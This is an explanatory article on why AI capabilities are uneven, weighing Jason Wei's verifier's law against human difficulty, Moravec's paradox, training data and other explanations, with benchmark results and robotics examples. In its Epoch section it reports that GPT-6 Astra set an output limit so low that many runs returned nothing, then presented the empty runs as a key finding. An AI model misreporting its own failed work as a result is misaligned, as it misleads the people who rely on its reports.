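# Why AI is good at some tasks and bad at others: ease of checking and its rival explanations

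## The uneven profile and the claim that checkable tasks come first

Artificial intelligence (AI) has different strengths and weaknesses from people. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce research mathematics and rework large codebases, yet they still get some questions wrong that most people find trivial. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The best-known explanation is that AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Other explanations point to the amount of training data a task has, its length, how much error it allows, or the choices of AI companies. Several explanations often fit the same tasks, which makes them hard to tell apart.

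Two results from one week in November 2026 illustrate the spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only code, 17 million lines of it, for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Within about a day, volunteers had run the code through several independently written checkers and certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

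*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which appeared four days after the release, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated runs and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so these figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, but they do show that the best models still fail at some.

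In office work too, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models its own routine tasks and graded the results as it would a colleague's. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models under test. Hong tested six models in November, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

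In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks the remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and lie mostly in taste. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version was a joyless website with tests. Kelly and colleagues' results qualify the claim about simple errors, which have become rare in the best models but still occur.

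### Uneven compared with what?

A capability profile shows how well an AI system does on each of many kinds of task, usually in comparison with people. People have uneven profiles too, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, count a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people. A model that was worse than people by the same margin at everything would not be jagged at all. Without the comparison with people, "uneven" would mean little, because scores in mathematics and vision have no natural common unit.

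Their method supplies the unit. For each task, take the model's score *x*, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ (the typical spread of human scores), and compute

z = (x − μ) / σ

which is the number of standard deviations by which the model stands above or below people. Morris and colleagues cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all the tasks.

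Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the human average on one benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) and below it on another. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, it scored 13.20 out of 15, compared with a human average of 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, compared with a human average of 64.2%.

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual reasoning | J |
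|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The later model is better at both tasks and also less jagged. With only two tasks, this comparison is just an illustration, and it depends a good deal on the baseline. The human mathematics scores come from competition entrants, a far more select group than adults in general. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would rank higher in mathematics and would probably look more jagged.

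This unevenness surprises people because, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. The phrase "jagged frontier" goes back to a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants using AI. According to Morris and colleagues, the line in that experiment between the tasks that AI could and could not take over did not match how hard people thought the tasks were. By April 2026 the idea had reached newspapers. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) contrasted AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad with chatbots that told a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, when he needed to take his car there.

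### Two stages of training

The verifiability explanation is based on how models learn. In pretraining, the first stage, a model receives some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over vast amounts of text gives the model fluent language and a great deal of knowledge.

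Training a model to continue text doesn't require anyone to judge whether the text is true or good. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the sliding-tile puzzle, in which a player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order. Bhatia writes each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the gap and one for "solved", and trains a small model to continue such sentences. The training favours the move in the recorded solution and doesn't separately test whether the model's own moves would solve the puzzle.

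Reinforcement learning (RL) adds such a test. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is a simulated task together with its scoring rule, such as a broken program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. The score can also come from people who choose the better of two answers, which is how companies have long taught chatbots to be helpful. But people are slow and expensive, and they disagree, whereas a test suite can score attempts continuously. If every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail score leaves the training program with no behaviour to favour, so RL depends on pretraining to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally.

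### Verifier's law

Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can check an answer to a task. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei made a general claim about it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025). He begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

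From this Wei derives "verifier's law". It has two parts. The ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve "all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei spells out verifiability as five conditions:

1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
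4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem by quality, beyond sorting right from wrong.

Wei treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to build an RL environment. Fast checks that run in parallel allow many rounds of adjustment to the model. When people agree on what is good and the checks have little noise, each adjustment moves the model in the right direction. A graded score also carries more information than a pass or fail. Models therefore learn faster on tasks with these properties, so Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

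Easy checks also help after training has ended. Google's AlphaEvolve, Wei's main example, generates candidate solutions to a single problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Such a system can keep working on one problem without having to do well on any other. Easy checks can also help a result win acceptance quickly. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within a day, although nobody had read it, because Lean had checked it. That speed does not by itself establish that easy checks during training gave Claude the ability to find the proof.

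Two features of verifiability complicate any test of Wei's account. First, people can make a task more checkable by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. Verifiability therefore depends partly on what companies pay for, and a task may be checkable today because a developer already wanted AI to do it. Second, some questions about a piece of work are easier to check than others. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files of the proof through machine checks without an error, while Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Machine checks easily settled whether the proof was correct, but judging whether an explanation of it is good takes experts and time.

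Wei's own evidence is weak. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, and Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade. A set of almost entirely checkable tasks cannot show whether AI does worse on other tasks. The qualification "possible to solve" also makes the claim harder to refute, since a defender can always say that an unsolved problem is impossible or has not been solved yet. Even so, the expectation has support well beyond AI enthusiasts. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, responded to the release of GPT-6 Astra with *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which predicted trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and "best performance in verifiable domains".

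### Level, rate and order

A predictor is a measurable feature of a task that is supposed to indicate how well, or how soon, AI will do it. This could mean predicting AI's current ability, how fast that ability is improving, or the order in which AI masters different tasks.

A model can improve quickly at a skill it is weak in. Between the two Gemini models, the z-score rose by 0.30 in mathematics and by 1.49 in visual reasoning, the weaker skill. Part of the difference arises because a perfect 15 on AIME gives a z-score of only 2.50, which limits how far the mathematics score can rise. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without rules or stated goals, is a more dramatic example. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the best verified scores on its semi-private games as 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September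 GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The September run let the model carry its own notes forward, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but the weakness measured in March had shrunk greatly within six months.

A little algebra shows how the three fit together. Suppose that ability at a task starts at level *a* and rises at a steady rate *r*, and that AI counts as having mastered the task at level *h*. Mastery then takes a time

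T = (h − a) / r

Real progress is rarely this steady, but the sketch shows what Wei's law covers. According to the first part of the law, *r* is higher for tasks that are easier to check, given the same training effort. This determines which tasks AI masters first only if the remaining distance to the threshold, *h* − *a*, is similar across tasks. AI can master a hard-to-check task first if pretraining has already brought its performance on that task close to the threshold.

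Morris and colleagues recall that in 2020 GPT-3, an OpenAI model that relied on pretraining, did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Sums are far easier to check than prose, so in this case the more checkable task did not come first. Wei's law presupposes reinforcement learning that works across many kinds of task, so GPT-3 does not refute it, but the case limits the law to the period since developers have had such a method.

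### What a rival explanation has to do

A rival explanation improves on verifiability only if it correctly predicts how AI does on tasks where verifiability gets it wrong. Many rivals fail this test because they single out the same tasks under a different description. If designers cannot put into words what makes a chart good, they also cannot write a rule for scoring charts, so AI's poor charts are equally good evidence for an explanation based on unwritten know-how and one based on checking. Developers' priorities raise a related problem. Where companies work on a task because it is checkable, their attention is part of the mechanism Wei describes. It becomes a rival explanation only where companies favour one of two equally checkable tasks, or spend heavily on progress in one that is hard to check. Researchers therefore have to measure the rival feature, whether unwritten know-how or developers'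 priorities, independently of how well AI does.

The useful cases are those in which checkability stays the same and performance differs, or the reverse. Lee gives one in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra holds the mathematics record on Epoch's scale, with 170, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A proof is no easier to check for OpenAI than for Anthropic, so the change of leader must come from something else. The steaming mugs question is another case, because a grader with the key can check the agreed answer instantly, yet good models still get such questions wrong. Wei could reply that the law concerns how easily training would fix the fault, and that developers may never have bothered to train for it. That is a fair reply, but it makes developers' choices a large part of the explanation.

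Ease of checking has eight rival explanations. The most intuitive is human difficulty, which predicts that AI will master tasks roughly in order of how hard people find them. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, nearly reverses that order, because abstract reasoning takes little computation and perception takes a great deal. A third explanation is training data: AI does best at what people have recorded most often, which in the sketch above means a higher starting level *a*. The architecture explanation traces particular failures to the way models take in text and images. The task-length explanation is that AI fails at long tasks because they offer more chances to go wrong. Error tolerance concerns the threshold *h*, since a system that fails now and then is useful for some jobs and useless for others. The tacit-knowledge explanation is that AI is limited where tasks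 depend on know-how that people use but have never written down. The commercial explanation is that AI is best wherever companies have devoted the most data, computing power and staff time.

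## Why tasks that are hard for people are not the ones that are hard for AI

How hard people find a task doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do it. Difficulty predicts people's own abilities fairly well. A student who can do calculus can nearly always add fractions, so a teacher who has seen the first skill doesn't test the second. If AI worked the same way, we could predict the order in which it would master tasks just by ranking them by how hard people find them.

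"Hard" has several meanings, however. A task can be hard because most people fail it, because it takes conscious effort, because it takes years of training, or because even a skilled person needs a long time to finish it. A task is often hard in one of these senses and easy in another, as two short questions show.

One chemistry exam question asks for the missing reagents in a two-step reaction that turns an acid into an amine. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, estimate that 99.97% of ordinary people would fail it. Another question, which spread on social media in February 2026, asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times. Five models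 were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% said "drive".

| Measure of difficulty | Chemistry question | Car-wash question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who fail | Nearly everyone, by people's own estimate | 28.5% |
| Felt effort | High | Almost none |
| Training needed | Years | None |
| Working time | Minutes, for a chemist | Seconds |

The last three rows are rough common-sense estimates, but the car-wash question is trivial by all of them. Judged by the share of people who fail, it is only slightly easier than adding 24,427 and 7,120, which has a difficulty of about 35 on the scale that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues use. People who get the car-wash question wrong probably don't notice any difficulty.

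Failure rates also depend on who answers and how carefully. People who click one of two buttons at random are wrong half the time on average, so Wunderlich's result could arise if 57% of people clicked at random and the rest answered correctly. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained volunteers judged 100 questions with a similar hidden requirement and chose the right action in 96.5% of their ratings. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

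### Comparing people and models question by question

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied whether models make more errors on questions that people consider harder, which they call difficulty concordance. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of question: sums, anagrams, geography, science, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. For each kind, they looked for a feature that matched how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram.

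Within each kind of question, accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high in every case except BLOOM on sums. But the models were unreliable even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on these, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. These models are now several generations old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering.

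Newer models show a similar pattern. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those for which all three were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles for which all three were wrong. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgment on real images. People correctly answered 87.2% of its questions about relations, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of those about thresholds, such as how many objects count as near. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and the model answered different subsets of the questions, but both did worse on thresholds. Astra did better than people on both types, and its lead was twice as large on thresholds.

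People find a sum with forty carries harder than a sum with one, which gives us reason to expect AI to make more errors on it. Ease of checking gives no such reason, because a computer can check both sums equally easily.

The relationship weakens once the questions cover more varied material. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took six benchmarks and the published results of more than 4,000 models on each. They estimated how hard each question was for models with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

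P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

and finds the values of θ and β that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues then compared β with human measures of difficulty, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Most correlations were close to zero. The two highest were 0.56, for the length of the answer in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in a set of school word problems. In the competition set the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08, so even the successful measures did not carry over from one kind of mathematics to another.

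Answer length and school grade are poor measures of how many people fail, though, and the correlation might be weak only for that reason. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used results from real students instead. The data covered English reading tests, the SAT (the American college admission test) and 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. When more than 20 models estimated how hard students would find each question, their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. Difficulty calculated from the models' own right and wrong answers matched the students' results even less well, and questions that were hard for students were often trivial for models.

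This is better evidence against the naive forecast than the school-grade comparison, but it probably overstates the mismatch. So few models took the test that the estimate for each question is based on about twenty answers, and noise in those estimates pushes any correlation towards zero.

### One number for many demands

Human difficulty predicts what is hard for AI better within one kind of task, because harder versions mostly demand more of the same thing, as a longer sum takes more carrying. The chemistry question and the car-wash question demand different things, which a single difficulty score doesn't show.

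*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single score with scores on 18 scales. Its method, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's beliefs. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In the paper's example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's abilities add up to 9 and the demands to 5, but the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2.

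To test the method, they had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, then trained a simple program to predict from the ratings which questions each of 15 models would get right. The program's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.84 on new questions of familiar kinds, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A program that used only the wording of the questions fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, no better than guessing.

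These scales still take human difficulty into account. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* and set their levels by roughly how many people could meet each demand, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5. So the share of people who can do something is informative, as long as researchers measure it separately for each ability.

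ADeLe cannot yet forecast AI progress, because it learns from a model's past results and so cannot predict which abilities the next model will gain. It also did worst on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model and the kind for which a forecast would now matter most. Its score for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar kinds of question to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

### What exams leave out

Exams for people mainly test things that some people do better than others. Much of the difficulty for medical students is remembering thousands of facts, and a licensing exam tests whether they have. As Mitchell notes in The Yale Review, such tests rest on the assumption that the person taking them has not memorised large parts of the internet. That assumption is false for a language model, so questions that are hard for people because they test recall may not be hard for the model.

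Conversely, exams tend to leave out what everyone can do. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers choose between candidates on specialist skills and take for granted that all of them can perceive, reason and communicate like other adults. Asking whether a car must be present to be washed wouldn't help rank candidates, so exams don't include that question. Moravec's paradox offers an evolutionary explanation for why people share these basic abilities. Whatever the reason, exam results provide little information about these abilities, so a high score doesn't show that a model has them.

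### Stock answers to familiar wording

Models usually know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but they don't always apply this kind of knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models requests that were physically impossible but full of numbers that suggested a calculation, such as a plan for carrying water in a slotted spoon. Some models noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the framing, the models could often state it.

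Li, Zhang and colleagues traced the car-wash error to the mention of a short distance. They compared the probability of "walk" with that of "drive" in seven open models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read directly, as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that properly accounted for the car would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The six models that got the original question wrong switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

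Even a correct answer can come from a stock response. If the purpose of the trip is to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine, and a model that has merely learned to say "drive" will now be wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote their 100 questions in pairs, one with the hidden requirement and one without, and calculated

S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the requirement has been removed. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always says "drive" gets 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the requirement applied and 18% of the time when it did not, for a score of 0.82. The human raters scored 0.87, and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88. On these pairs, the strongest models of early 2026 were close to people, although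 Llama 4 Scout scored only 0.41.

The pairs also cast doubt on easy remedies. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% by making it state the situation and the task before answering. This suggests the model already had the ability, but Jo's test counted only how often it said "drive". Li, Zhang and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on one-sided questions by 9 points but did not improve its score on the pairs.

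### Benchmarks that people pass and AI fails

Some researchers look for such gaps deliberately. The ARC-AGI puzzles and SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, are both designed around questions that ordinary people can answer and leading models cannot. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) does the same for vision with 85 questions that require scanning an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and coding, got 3.5%.

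These results refute the claim that AI can do whatever people find easy, since one clear exception is enough to refute it. They cannot show that AI is generally bad at what people find easy, because of how the questions are chosen. Suppose that people and a model each get 98% of 10,000 everyday questions right, and that their mistakes are unrelated. People will get about 196 questions right that the model gets wrong. A benchmark made of those questions would show people at 100% and the model at zero, although the two are equally good. A benchmark made of the 196 or so questions that only the model got right would reverse the scores. The same caution applies to the Dutch puzzles that GPT-5.6 Sol solved and people did not, since *The Shared Word* selects that group by whether people failed.

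Wu and colleagues kept a question only if a strong model had failed it, and they say that their benchmark exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how common they are. Li, Zhang and colleagues fixed their 100 questions before showing them to any model. Four models tested on both sets scored between 14.4% and 44.5% on the questions selected for failure, and between 92% and 100% on the questions fixed in advance when the hidden requirement applied. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the tests also differ in other ways, notably that Li, Zhang and colleagues offered two fixed options.

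Such benchmarks also become outdated quickly because their designers target the weaknesses of current models. AI's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose steeply in six months, but the games became no easier for people during that time, so how hard they are for people cannot explain why AI improved when it did.

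## Moravec's paradox: old skills, new skills and the problem of robots

People may misjudge what is hard for AI because they go by their own abilities, which evolution shaped very unevenly. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers of the time could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but nobody could give a machine the sight and movement of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by the age of the skills involved, in a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. The argument has four steps:

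1. Perception and movement are old. Moravec credits the brain areas behind them with a billion years of experience and thinks abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, which makes it at least ten thousand times younger.
2. Over that time natural selection made animals extremely good at seeing and moving. People inherited these abilities and use them without effort, so they don't notice how much work the brain is doing.
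3. Abstract thought has had no such refinement. It feels hard because people are bad at it, and the problems themselves may be fairly simple.
4. To equal people, an engineer therefore has less to achieve in abstract thought than in perception and movement, so machines should reach the human level in abstract thought first.

The popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa, is looser than Moravec's explanation, which ranks skills by how long natural selection has worked on them. Biologists could in principle estimate that time without testing any AI. The explanation's weakest step is the inference that old skills are hard to match, which holds only if evolution kept finding better designs. Communication, for example, is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can talk.

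### Erdil's version

That counterexample comes from Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, who thought Moravec's explanation was important but incomplete. Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) starts from how little information genes can hold. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, so recording the strength of each in one byte would take about 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the whole human genome at about 400 megabytes, roughly 250,000 times less.

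Evolution could therefore shape only the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. It could not have stored a billion years of experience there, although Moravec's wording suggests it did. Every child still has to learn to pick up a cup by practising.

Erdil then compares how much computation people and machines need in order to learn. The brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so

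(10^14 to 10^16 operations per second) × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 operations

Leading AI systems already train with more computation than this and with far more data. If they learned as efficiently as the brain does, Erdil argues, they would be superhuman by now. So the brain must have better ways of learning, at least for some tasks. Erdil expects these to be old tasks that also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Communication is old too, but an animal gained little from being good at it while the rest of its species was bad at it.

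Nobody can directly observe how strongly natural selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ, since strong selection leaves people much alike. Genes might make one person ten times as productive in mathematics as another, but they don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as efficient. People also tend to call a skill hard when experts far outdo everyone else, which is why chess seems harder than walking. Erdil predicts that, for the same amount of training, AI will take over tasks sooner when the gap between the typical person and the best is larger.

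An advantage of this predictor is that researchers could measure it without looking at AI's results, though the measurement would be difficult. In the comments on the essay, one reader pointed out that hardly anyone could equal an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another replied that a typical 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about 4.5 times the fastest runner's time, but would still lose to the best chess players even if given 4.5 times as long to think. Running and chess have no common unit for comparing these gaps. Equal training is also hard to arrange, because all adults have practised walking for decades but few have practised chess for as long.

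Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, much of art and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later because their work needs dexterity. Erdil thought teachers and pharmacists lacked this protection, even though they also work in person, because their jobs need little dexterity. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil wrote more generally that AI should first match people where it has "more of a data advantage and less of an algorithmic disadvantage". Adding data makes the theory more plausible but harder to test against its rivals. For example, AI's ability at software engineering could be explained by how young the skill is or by the enormous amount of code programmers have published.

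### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful, and notes that people repeat it as fact although nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Discussions of the paradox leave out most of the tasks that would go on such a plot:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
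|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like those in the top left cell, and few people notice. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks like those in the bottom right. Narayanan also puts in that cell the many problems that mathematicians have strong reasons to expect have no fast exact solution method. Tasks in the other two cells attract attention because they make either good tests of progress or useful products.

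This selection can create an apparent paradox even when difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI are unrelated. Suppose that 4,000 tasks are spread evenly over the four cells, so the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. If researchers discuss 90% of the tasks in the two interesting cells and 10% of the rest, the correlation among the tasks they discuss will be −0.8. Narayanan concludes that the paradox really describes what AI researchers find worth working on.

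The objection refutes the slogan. Kordi and colleagues' results also count against it, because they found near-zero correlations between how difficult tasks are for humans and for models, and the slogan predicts strongly negative ones. Their benchmarks included no physical tasks, however. Moravec's own argument is less vulnerable because it makes no prediction about share prices. A fair test of his argument would sort skills by evolutionary age before looking at how AI performs on them.

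Narayanan's historical objection is about computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but needed graphics chips to make them work. Anyone who relied on the paradox would have had no warning of this improvement, and Narayanan thinks people who rely on it now are wrongly reassured about robots in the same way.

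The case is evidence against using the paradox to predict when computers will acquire a skill, but the paradox did fairly well at predicting the order. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but, by Erdil's account, couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. Vision still isn't entirely solved, as Kelly and colleagues showed with elementary questions.

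### Is reasoning really the easy part?

Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which applied explicit rules to work out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well where the rules were complete, as in chess, and failed elsewhere. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which supporters of the paradox count as hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, since in people it builds on everything that animal brains learned earlier. He thinks AI is still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research.

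The results of 2026 support only part of this. Narayanan could class mathematics with chess because it has fixed rules for what counts as a proof. But those rules don't determine which concepts to define or which intermediate results to aim for, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude needed a great many of both. AI reasoning is plainly no longer confined to narrow puzzles. However, no model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's trials, which supports Narayanan's claim about replacing researchers.

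Moravec's argument from evolutionary age cannot explain why AI is so much better at proving theorems than at designing experiments, because the two skills are about equally recent. Ease of checking does give a reason for the difference. Narayanan himself suggests that AI may be limited in law because there is no quick, accurate way to check which of a million legal arguments are good, whereas the rules of chess determine which games a program has won.

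### Old and new skills in language models

Moravec's ranking can also be compared with the abilities of models that have no body. Prunty and colleagues used their version of ADeLe to rate how much 19,535 test questions demanded each of 16 mental abilities. They merged abilities that tended to be demanded by the same questions, which left eight. They then used a statistical model to estimate the level that six Google and OpenAI systems had reached on each. One point on their scale corresponds to one level of demand.

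| Ability | Average estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Understanding other people | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and imagining actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Working out how to use things to reach a goal | 1.22 | 56.8% |
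| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Babies acquire it early and many other animals have it, so Moravec would predict its place at the bottom of the ranking. The rest of the ranking fits his view less well. Understanding other people comes second, even though monkeys and apes have long needed to understand one another. Planning actions comes near the bottom, although STRIPS could plan how to stack blocks and Moravec considered that easy. The supply of text explains the order better, because people constantly write about facts and about each other, but seldom mention that a cup hidden behind a box is still there.

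The estimated gaps are less certain than they look. Nearly every question required both language and planning, and accuracy on the two sets differed by only 1.5 points. The difference in level therefore depends on how the statistical model attributes each failure to different abilities, and it was least able to separate the three weakest abilities from the others. Also, none of the six systems dates from late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, had already reached 4.25 on planning, against 2.37 for the next best, but object permanence remained among its weakest abilities.

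### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots provide the most direct test of Moravec's prediction. When a computer beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, a person had to move the pieces. The robotics company Physical Intelligence recalls this in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), where it describes attempting household challenges that Benjie Holson had proposed in a blog post. The challenges included opening a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The company further trained its existing robot model, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. Two of the hardest challenges, including peeling an orange by hand, were physically impossible for the robots' grippers, so hardware explains part of the robots' lag.

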